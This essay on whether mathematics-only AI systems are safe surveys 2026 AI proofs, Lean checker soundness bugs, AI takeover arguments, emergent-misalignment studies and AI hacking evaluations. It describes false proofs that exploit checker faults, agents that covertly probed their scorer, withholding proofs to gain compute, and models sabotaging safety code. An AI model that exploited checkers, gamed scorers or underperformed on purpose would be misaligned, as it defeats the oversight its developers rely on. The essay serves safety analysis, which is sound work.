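FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. When Epoch launched the benchmark's hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. A saturated test is too easy to distinguish the best systems.

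AI companies have since turned to problems that no human had solved. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. The proof shows that in these equations a fluid starting at rest can reach infinite speed in finite time if an outside force acts on it. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* (2026).

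Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, which an unreleased model produced after being given roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

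The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the number of primes below any number strays as little as possible from a known estimate. The organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. They have not yet released a data file that one key step requires, so nobody else can fully check the paper.

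These results all came from models that also write prose and code, and people publish and read what the models write. The results show how strong the skill has become, but they do not test the strict arrangement of a proof-only system.

### Faults in the proof checker

The argument for harmlessness relies on the checker, and in 2026 people found several faults in Lean. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes one. Lean had two ways of evaluating an expression that extracts one character from an extremely distant position in a text. One returned an empty text and the other returned the whole original. Lean could therefore "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from such a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

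This fault lay outside the kernel. A careful user could have noticed the trick because Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, and the list for this proof included an extra one about the compiler, the program that turns Lean code into machine instructions.

Faults in the kernel are more serious. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The fault could make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if hostile code ran in the same process, where such code already had cruder ways to cheat. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple process on whole numbers. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof relied on another kernel fault. The developers had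 a fix one hour after the fault was reported. But Lean (2026) warned that this fault also worked against Comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs that may be deceptive.

Running several independent checkers helps, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one bad proof in 1,000, independently of each other, only one randomly chosen bad proof in a million would get past both. The protection is weaker against a misaligned system, which would look for bugs rather than choose proofs at random. Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the Lean fault and an unrelated one in nanoda, an outside checker. In a later case that the Lean project described, nanoda accepted the same false proof as Lean's own kernel.

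A false verdict from a proof checker causes harm only when someone acts on it. An error about the Collatz conjecture would endanger nobody, but if a chemical plant installs any control software the checker approves, an error could put dangerous software in charge of the plant.

A Lean proof can also do damage while Lean is processing it, because the source file is a program as well as a proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains that the file can run almost any code during translation, including code that writes to the disk and tampers with Lean itself. A system that returns Lean source code may therefore have much more access than its operators intended, especially if the machine that checks the proof is connected to the internet.

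Operators can close this route by passing on only the translated steps, in a data file with no executable code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the people who checked the Riemann proof did this. They gave the file to several checkers written in different programming languages. The announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) explains that two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

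Specialists disagree about how well these defences will hold. "Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug" announces a $256 bet between its two authors, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result passes Comparator and then survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. He expects this because companies are starting to train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and models trained on rewards often learn to cheat. Thomas, who reviews Lean code professionally, also expects more faults and cheating, but he bets against Max because a false proof tends to look odd when experts examine it in several ways. For example, when someone converts the faulty definition in the Collatz "disproof" back into ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

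Thomas's argument seems strong for short proofs. But he worries about a small trick inside a very large file, and the most important proofs are now very large.

### People who apply a result

People can also use a correct result to do harm. RSA, a common encryption method, is a good example because its arithmetic is short enough to follow in full.

Suppose the owner of a key picks two prime numbers, 61 and 53, and multiplies them to get n = 3233. The owner also subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 60 × 52 = 3120. Next the owner picks e = 17, which shares no factor with 3120, and looks for a number d such that 17 × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3120. The answer is d = 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1. The owner publishes n and e and keeps d secret.

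To send the owner the number 65, a customer computes

65¹⁷ mod 3233 = 2790

where "mod 3233" means the remainder after division by 3233. The customer sends 2790, and the owner recovers the message:

2790²⁷⁵³ mod 3233 = 65

An attacker who knows only 3233 and 17 can try dividing 3233 by each prime in turn. The sixteenth prime, 53, divides it exactly, giving 61. The attacker can then compute 3120 and 2753 just as the owner did. Real keys resist this attack because n usually has more than 600 digits.

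Factoring the public modulus 3233 and computing the private exponent 2753 harm no one by themselves. The harm begins when someone uses 2753 to decrypt the intercepted ciphertext 2790 or to forge the key owner's digital signature. The system that did the arithmetic needs no connection to the victim, because a user can copy out its answer.

Deleting the proofs gives limited protection, because a user can still find a factor from the verdicts alone. The smaller factor of 3233 must lie between 2 and 56, since 57 × 57 is too large. The user can halve that range with each statement, starting with "some number from 2 to 29 divides 3233", and find the factor in six verdicts. A 2,048-bit key, a common size, would need about 1,024 verdicts, or about 17 hours at one verdict a minute.

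This is misuse, because the user supplies the harmful goal and picks the statements. A misaligned system in the same arrangement could factor a bank's key but would have no way to obtain an encrypted message or tell anyone the factors.

AI systems have also produced a result about the difficulty of computation, on which encryption depends. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that the time needed to decide whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula grows exponentially, in the worst case, with the number of variables. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) points out that even if experts confirm the disproof, it does not automatically give faster methods for practical problems. RSA never depended on this hypothesis. Mathematicians have long known factoring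 methods that take less than exponential time, which is one reason real keys are so long. A theorem like this could threaten someone's messages only if somebody developed it into a practical attack and ran that attack against a real key.

### Answers that are dangerous to know

An AI system could contribute to a disaster by correctly answering a question asked with good intentions. For example, the solution to an open problem in physics might make a terrible weapon easy to build.

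The recent results on equations from physics do not look like this. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that the equations can stop describing a fluid by predicting infinite speed, which real water never reaches. OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of that problem, considers the proof very important but doubts that it will change how physicists work. The theory's predictions already matched experiments extremely well. However, both problems are famous for their mathematical depth, so they are weak evidence about a problem chosen for its military value.

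A theorem about physics always has the form "if these equations hold, then this follows". Someone must still test whether the equations describe a real material. The need for that test protects people least where the science is already well established. If researchers put an accurate model of chemistry into a formal statement, they could ask for a proof that a molecule with certain properties exists. The most direct proof would identify the molecule, much as the most direct proof that 3233 is not prime gives its factors. The reader would still need a laboratory to make the molecule.

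Even a verdict without a proof can help people who would misuse it. If a checker confirmed that a fast method of factoring exists, without revealing the method, many people would start looking for it with much more confidence. The operators can withhold the verdict, but they cannot withdraw it after publishing it.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians used to accept a proof after experts had read it and agreed it was sound. Nobody has read the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says his work with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has since compressed the code to about 76,000 lines. Five physicists accepted the Yang–Mills proof after confirming that its Lean code addressed the right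 problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" its 1,147-page written version.

Accepting such proofs is reasonable if the checkers work, since a computer does not get tired or skip a step. But a checker tests only the exact statement in the code, so specialists had to confirm that Alpöge's code states the Riemann hypothesis. The written version may also differ from the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

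Such gaps matter more when a proof concerns a machine. An engineer might ask for a proof that a lift's doors never open between floors, but forget to require that they open at the ground floor in a fire. A misaligned system that writes both the control program and the proof can choose any program that satisfies the statement, including one that traps people. This goes beyond the proof-only arrangement because the program runs in the lift.

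More than half of the main results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have no Lean proof, so readers have to find the errors themselves, which can be very hard. One mathematician found the manuscript on a favourite problem of his so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor, according to a colleague in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Even if experts could check any single manuscript, they may not have time to check hundreds.

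A misaligned system could exploit this by placing a deliberate error where nobody is likely to look. The error would do harm only if people trusted the result and built something that depended on it. The sign error that OpenAI found looks like an ordinary mistake, and a deceptive system would probably choose a less visible one. The strict arrangement prevents this by rejecting any written argument that lacks a formal proof.

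### The Riemann hypothesis scenario

In a well-known thought experiment, people ask a machine to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and it takes over the world's resources to build computers for the task. People usually credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, attributes it only "possibly" to him, in slightly different words. In the entry's version, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. It needs no hatred of people to do this, since more computing power makes a proof more likely.

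The scenario requires a goal that extends beyond the proof, knowledge of the world, and a channel. Without any one of them, it fails.

A system that does mathematics has a reason to acquire computers and to stop people from switching it off only if its goal is about the state of the world. A system could be very good at choosing the next step of a proof without having any goal about whether the proof gets finished. A system whose goal is to settle a hypothesis by any means does have such a reason. It might not stop after finding a proof, because it could always use more computers to become more certain that the proof is right. Both systems might produce the same proofs during training, so their developers could find it hard to tell them apart.

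The machine must also know that other computers exist, that people control them and that it could obtain them. A system trained only on mathematics would have less evidence of this, although the statements people choose and the time limits they set would give it some information about those people.

Finally, the system needs a way to acquire resources. A system with a bank account could rent computers. A proof-only system might exploit a fault in the checker to run code on the host computer. A harmless-looking bug would be most dangerous if it allowed this.

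A much weaker channel would remain even if the checker were perfect. Suppose the operators double the system's computing time whenever it fails to find a proof. The system can then get more computing time by withholding proofs it could have given. It might not need to know that the operators exist. If its training rewarded the total number of proofs over many rounds, it could learn that early failures lead to longer time limits and more proofs later. Operators can prevent this by fixing the computing time in advance.

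AI has now done the task in the thought experiment without seizing anything. This is only slight evidence against the scenario, which concerns a system with a particular kind of goal that nobody has shown Claude to have. Companies also supply computing power willingly, so OpenAI's system had no need to steal computers for the roughly 88 hours it worked on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Yudkowsky sees the Riemann proof as a warning sign. In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he compares it to a private company's announcement that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Such uranium is not weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI systems very good at anything with a definite test, including developing better AI systems.

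The proof alone does not confirm that prediction about other skills. Developing AI systems also involves running experiments and changing software. A system confined to proofs could do neither, even if it had learned how.

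## Whether abstract skill stays separate from skill in the world

Under the proof-only arrangement, a general language model may still have extensive knowledge of people and computers, which it could use if a fault or a careless operator gave it a channel other than the proof checker. A system that had learned only mathematics would be safer because it would lack the knowledge to exploit that channel. Whether such a system could also be a superb mathematician depends on how closely mathematical skill is tied to other skills.

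Developers train a general language model on text about passwords, flattery and bank transfers before they train it on mathematics. A mathematics-only system would be trained only on mathematical statements and proofs. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, came close to this. Its developers trained its language model from scratch on about 100 million program-generated geometry examples. Together with a conventional geometry solver, the model solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. AlphaGeometry has no evident way to learn about fraud, but it is also very far from being able to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

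### Hubinger's STEM AI proposal

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, discusses a plan called STEM AI. A developer would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The developer would also use transparency tools to inspect the model's internal computations and check that they deal only with such problems.

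The plan is attractive mainly because a model without a detailed picture of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking its developers. Hubinger also suspects that a model that represents agents, such as people, is more likely to become an agent itself.

One of his concerns is that the best possible performer on these problems would probably seek resources at people's expense, like the machine in the Riemann hypothesis scenario. The plan therefore depends on transparency tools that catch this kind of goal-seeking before it develops.

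A model that considers only the problems it is given could also create a second model that considers other things. Suppose the problem is to write a program that keeps a factory running smoothly. The best answer might be a program that learns from experience, and once it is running in the factory, it can learn about the staff. Hubinger sees two possible remedies. Developers could try to stop the model from searching internally for the best way to meet an objective, or they could make sure that any such search is "myopic", meaning that it judges each output by a fixed standard and ignores the output's consequences.

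In 2020, Hubinger was unsure whether learning methods would do as well on scientific problems as on language. General models trained on language went on to produce the major mathematical results of 2026, so developers have had little reason to accept the restrictions of STEM AI. This doesn't show that a restricted system would have failed.

Finally, he doubts how useful STEM AI would be. It might cure major illnesses, but it could not help researchers align other AI systems, because its safety depends on never thinking about people. It could even make matters worse if its inventions made advanced AI easier to build but no easier to align.

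STEM AI also covers more than mathematics. Ignorance of people mainly weakens skills that work through people, such as persuasion. It has much less effect on skills that work through laboratories, such as designing a dangerous molecule.

### Why some researchers want to avoid models of humans

*Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), gives the fuller case for keeping knowledge of people out of an AI system. They use "human model" to mean whatever a system has learned about what people prefer or approve of, or how they think.

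Their first reason is that human models make it harder to check a system's work. They imagine asking a system to design public transport for a new city. If the system knows only about transport, a design that looks good to the planners probably is good, but if it also knows what planners like, it may have found a design that merely looks good.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that each system produces 200 designs, half of them good, and that planners approve every good one. They also approve 10 of the 100 bad designs from a system that knows only about transport, so 91% of its approved designs are good. If a system that knows the planners' tastes can get 80 of its bad designs approved, that share falls to 56%.

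Avoiding human models does not remove the problem entirely. When developers reject designs that look bad and adjust the system, they also select for systems whose mistakes they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker because the system itself is not aiming for approval.

Their second reason is that programming errors are more dangerous in a system that represents human preferences. If a plus sign becomes a minus sign, a puzzle-solving system may fail at puzzles, but a system that represents human preferences could pursue whatever people most dislike. They also argue that a system with accurate models of people is only a small change away from one that manipulates them.

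They also give two smaller reasons. A very detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-seeking people might develop goal-seeking parts. They think the second effect is small.

They do not consider their arguments decisive, and they admit it is unclear how to use a superb theorem prover to bring about a good future for humanity. The argument about checking is also weaker for formal proofs than for city planning. A program judges the proof, so knowing what pleases people would not help the system, though knowing the program's bugs would.

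### Yudkowsky's argument from generality

The case for a mathematics-only system assumes that mathematical skill can grow very large by itself. In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in a long written conversation. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, suggested that a system trained to prove theorems could become far better than any human without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky's replies amount to an argument with four steps:

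1. People prove theorems with general problem-solving abilities. A mathematician picks smaller results to aim for and searches for steps that lead to them. Our ancestors used the same abilities to make stone handaxes and to deal with one another.
2. When training pushes a system to do very well at a hard task, it tends to find general problem-solving patterns of this kind.
3. General patterns work on other subjects too, including people and events.
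4. Pushing a system far enough in one field is therefore liable to make it good at steering the world, even if nobody wanted that.

He illustrates the second and third steps with cars. A developer can train a system to drive red cars and refuse to drive blue ones, but can't make one that drives red cars very well and is unable to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common.

As evidence, Yudkowsky points out that people design cars although no part of the brain evolved for car design. He also recalls a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI systems to need separate training for many specific fields. The language model GPT-3 later proved more general than even Yudkowsky had argued such systems would be.

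The conclusion is weaker for mathematics than for most other skills. Yudkowsky expects theorem proving to carry over to other fields relatively late, and he thinks someone could plausibly build a superhuman theorem prover that isn't an agent. Such a system might memorize a huge number of shallow patterns from practice against itself and combine them with a very deep search. He is not sure this would work, but his view of intelligence doesn't rule it out.

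The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is also the hardest to assess. Yudkowsky says he has had little success explaining the general patterns. He argues instead that people who don't know what two skills have in common will predictably overestimate how separate they are. Ngo replies that people who don't know how different abilities work also tend to make the opposite mistake and lump them together. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too ready to assume that any thinking being both sees and hears. Because ignorance could mislead us in either direction, pointing it out does not settle how separable mathematics is.

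### Replies from the differences between humans and machines

Human mathematicians are weak evidence for the first two steps. None of our ancestors survived by proving theorems, so natural selection did not favor a separate ability for it. Anyone who proves theorems has to reuse abilities that evolved for something else. We would see this reuse whether or not theorem proving requires it, and a machine trained on proofs from the beginning has no older abilities to reuse.

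Ngo thinks people want power largely because seeking it resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over a tribe. Evolution put very little pressure on human brains to do science well, so he expects it to be much easier to build a machine that matches Einstein at science than one that matches the best humans at gaining power. Yudkowsky broadly agrees, but thinks Ngo will overestimate how good a machine can get at science before skill at gaining power also appears.

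Ngo also expects that systems won't learn abilities that their training tasks never reward. For example, a system trained on problems lasting a few hours might lose track of what it is doing after a week, and so fail to carry out a long plan. Yudkowsky responds with the example of TransformerXL, an earlier language model. As he remembers it, its developers trained it on passages of about 380 tokens and then found that it could handle about 4,000. Short training tasks may therefore limit a system less than they appear to.

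In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Daniel Filan later asked Ngo about the debate. Ngo agreed with much of Yudkowsky's argument as a claim about extremely capable systems. A system very good at finding intermediate steps towards a goal will tend to treat people as intermediate steps too, and making an exception for them becomes increasingly unnatural. But he doubted that abilities are so tightly linked in systems only somewhat better than humans. He hoped that AI systems would surpass people at research before they surpassed them at seeking power.

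The two men therefore disagree mainly about the level of ability at which the skills become inseparable. If that level is far above human, people could get a great deal of mathematics from a system that is still poor at manipulating anyone, but the mathematics-only plan gains little if that level is close to what is needed to prove the most valuable theorems.

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky considers science riskier than mathematics, partly because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to distinguish between them. He places a system that only analyses existing data, such as readings from a particle collider it neither built nor ran, somewhere between the two.

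### What a mathematics-only system could learn about people

Another reply is that mathematics contains no facts about people or computers. No one can deduce the existence of email from the axioms of arithmetic. A system that knows only the axioms and their consequences has no reason to think a physical world exists, so it can't plan to act in it.

In practice, some facts about the world would leak in. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even very abstract puzzles contain information about the people who set them. If problems arrive in order of difficulty, the order shows what the setters find hard. Numbers in base ten suggest that the setters count in tens, and many questions about factoring large numbers suggest that somebody cares about the answers. The hardware can also leak information, because a computation that runs out of memory shows that the machine is finite.

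These clues contain little information. A very able system might infer from them that something chose its problems, but it wouldn't learn what a password is or how to calm a suspicious bank clerk. Developers can reduce the information further by letting the system invent its own problems, as game-playing programs learn by playing against themselves.

The reply about missing facts still leaves Yudkowsky's argument mostly intact, because his argument is about ability, and facts are much easier to supply. If a system has learned a general way to solve problems, someone could quickly give it the missing facts by connecting it to an encyclopedia. Missing facts therefore protect people much as missing access does, and both protections fail once the system gets the wrong connection to the outside world. A missing ability would protect people for longer, since the system would need more training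 to acquire it.

### Whether training on mathematics improves other skills

Experiments can show how far gains in mathematics spread to other tasks, at least in general models. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models on four mathematics tests, four tests of other reasoning and four tests of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

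To measure the spread, they divided the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

transferability index = 100 × (gain on other tests) ÷ (gain in mathematics)

If a model's mathematics scores doubled and its other scores rose by half, the index would be 50. A negative index means the other scores fell while mathematics improved.

The training method mattered more than the model's size or design. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy worked solutions. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had the higher index, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning often became worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

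Because those models also differed in other ways, Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one general model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning. The other two learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, one with the larger model's long reasoning included and one without it. The scores below are percentages.

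| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Copying, with long reasoning | Copying, without long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

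The programming result is the most relevant to hacking. One copy was trained with reinforcement learning on only mathematics problems, yet its programming score rose by about 11 points. The other two copies became worse at programming.

The planning result is probably less informative, though it looks more alarming. The copy that barely improved at mathematics gained the most at planning, so mathematical skill can't explain the jump. The original model may have scored low because it was bad at giving answers in the form the test required. The planning test also distorts the index. The copy that learned without long reasoning has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, almost entirely because its planning score rose so much and its mathematics score so little.

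Huan and colleagues explain the difference between the methods by how much each one changes the model. Reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to use logical words such as "but" and "so", while supervised fine-tuning also changed many words unrelated to the task. Their measurements of the model's internal states only partly support this explanation, because shifts of similar size accompanied opposite changes in test scores. On the tests that need little reasoning, reinforcement learning shifted the internal states by 36.9 units and copying with long reasoning shifted them by 38.2, but the average score rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.1 with copying.

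These results give Yudkowsky's argument some support, since practice at mathematics improved at least one skill used to act on computers. But every copy began as a general model that could already program. The training may have improved its use of knowledge it already had, which a mathematics-only system would lack. None of the tests measured persuasion or hacking.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change how a general model tends to behave. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. On a chosen set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

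The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code to use in a security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the model appears to have learned something about the assistant's intentions. Training on lists of numbers, many with sinister associations, such as 666, also produced misaligned answers, mostly when the questions were formatted like the training data.

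Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got a stronger effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

An Anthropic study used a method closer to how developers train models for mathematics. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in other situations. When the researchers asked it to work on code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. A developer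 who rewards a general model for every proof that a faulty checker accepts might cause something similar.

These experiments measure how models tend to behave, so they don't show that narrow training gives a model new skills. Their results also depend on the human writing that general models were already trained on. GPT-4o could act like a villain because that writing contains many villains. A system trained only on mathematics could still learn to cheat its checker, but it would have no such character to imitate.

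### GPT-6 Astra as evidence

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed the hardest tier of FrontierMath, is also very good at hacking. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified it as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its risk framework. One might conclude that any model that good at mathematics will also be dangerous to computers.

Astra shows only that the two skills can occur together in a general model, not that one produces the other. Its developers built it to be good at many things, including programming, and a larger model with more training tends to improve on most of them at once.

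To find out whether mathematical skill carries over to hacking, researchers would need a system trained only on mathematics and about as good at it as Astra. They could then give the same programming manuals to that system and to a much weaker one, also trained only on mathematics, and measure how quickly each learned to break into a test computer. If the stronger system learned much faster, it would already have had a more general ability that it couldn't apply to hacking until it learned about computers.

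## Programming and hacking

A system that has learned about computers can write instructions for other machines to carry out, which a mathematics-only system cannot do. It can also learn to hack, that is, to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. Hacking causes damage on other people's machines, but a system can do most of the work on its developer's isolated computer.

### Four steps from code to damage

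Suppose an online shop works out each bill by multiplying price by quantity. Its programmers forgot to reject negative quantities, so an order for minus five lamps at $40 each produces a bill of minus $200, and the shop pays the customer. An AI system that stole from the shop this way could take four steps, and each needs a different amount of contact with the outside world:

1. **Writing code.** The system writes a program that places orders. It needs only a request and some knowledge of a programming language. To test the program it also needs a computer, but that computer can be sealed off from everything else.
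2. **Finding a flaw.** The system reads the shop's software and notices the missing check. Anyone can download open-source software, which much of the internet runs on, so a copy inside the sealed computer is enough. If the shop keeps its code private, the system has to obtain the code or probe the live website.
3. **Showing in isolation that the flaw can be exploited.** The system runs a copy of the shop, orders minus five lamps and sees the bill go negative. This takes feedback from the copy, but no money moves.
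4. **Using the flaw against the live system.** The order goes to the real shop. The system needs a connection, or a person who places the order for it.

Only the last step harms the shop, but the third step still produces something dangerous, because an exploit (an input or program that takes advantage of a flaw) usually works on every computer that runs the same version of the software. If a thousand shops use the same checkout program, an exploit that works on a test copy will usually work on all of them. A criminal who reads the result can do the last step alone, whereas a misaligned system must find its own way to reach the shops.

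A demonstration on a copy also leaves out facts about the real shop, which may have changed its settings, installed a newer version, or had an employee check every refund. The system can learn these facts only from the shop itself, so the last step often requires feedback as well as a way to send messages. Similarly, an attacker who breaks a code mathematically doesn't need a software flaw but must still reach a real message or account.

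### Why programming is a delayed form of action

Code that a model writes takes effect when somebody runs it, and shutting down the model does not affect copies of the code that other people have installed.

AI agents have already left behind code that ran after they stopped. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that tried to find out how an automated program scored their work. They set up small programs that started when an agent submitted its answer and then sent information about the scorer to other agents.

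Delayed action matters most when one program becomes part of many others. Developers build software from packages that other people wrote, so a harmful change to a popular package can reach companies that have never heard of its author. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack. A model that can propose code but not run it could still carry out such an attack if the package's maintainers accepted its code.

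The main protection is then the reviewers who read the code before anyone installs it. They can refuse a harmful change, so this arrangement is much safer than letting the model install its own code. But a deliberate flaw may look exactly like an ordinary mistake. The missing check in the lamp shop could be either, and a reviewer who found it would probably fix it without suspecting the author.

### AISI's simulated network attacks

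The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has measured AI models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges in April 2026. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025.

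A real intrusion involves many such feats in a row, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave updated results in May.

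| Model | The Last Ones, completed | Cooling Tower, completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, version tested in April | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version tested by May | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier AISI figure of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, small differences are weak evidence. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of completing The Last Ones, their scores would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version improved. The number of steps completed in unsuccessful attempts is also better evidence, where available. The April version averaged 22 of 32 steps over all its attempts, against 16 for Claude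 Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

Later models do better still. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the simulation, presumably on average, since older models had already finished it in some attempts. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, does about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which is roughly seven months older than the leading models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, run it on their own computer and choose what to connect it to, so the limits other developers place on their own models' connections don't restrict it.

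### What a closed range leaves out

Completing a range shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack without help. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it was inside them. That last condition is important because the ranges give the model initial access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain.

The ranges also have no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a defender, who would then end the attack. Only about 19% of otherwise successful attacks would go unnoticed, so a model that succeeds in 60% of attempts on the undefended range would succeed in about 12% on the defended one. A model that is good at avoiding detection would do better, but tests on the undefended range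 don't measure this skill.

A failed attempt is also hard to interpret. As The Decoder notes, the model may lack hacking skill, or it may have lost track of a long plan. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, it got stuck on ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial equipment, so the failure provides little evidence about its ability to attack that equipment.

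Finally, AISI told the models to attack, so the results measure their capability but don't show whether they would attack without being told to.

### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI sorts its models' dangerous capabilities into levels under a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework. A model at the High level for cybersecurity, as OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains, can develop working attacks on well-defended systems from a distance or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The Critical level is higher, and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

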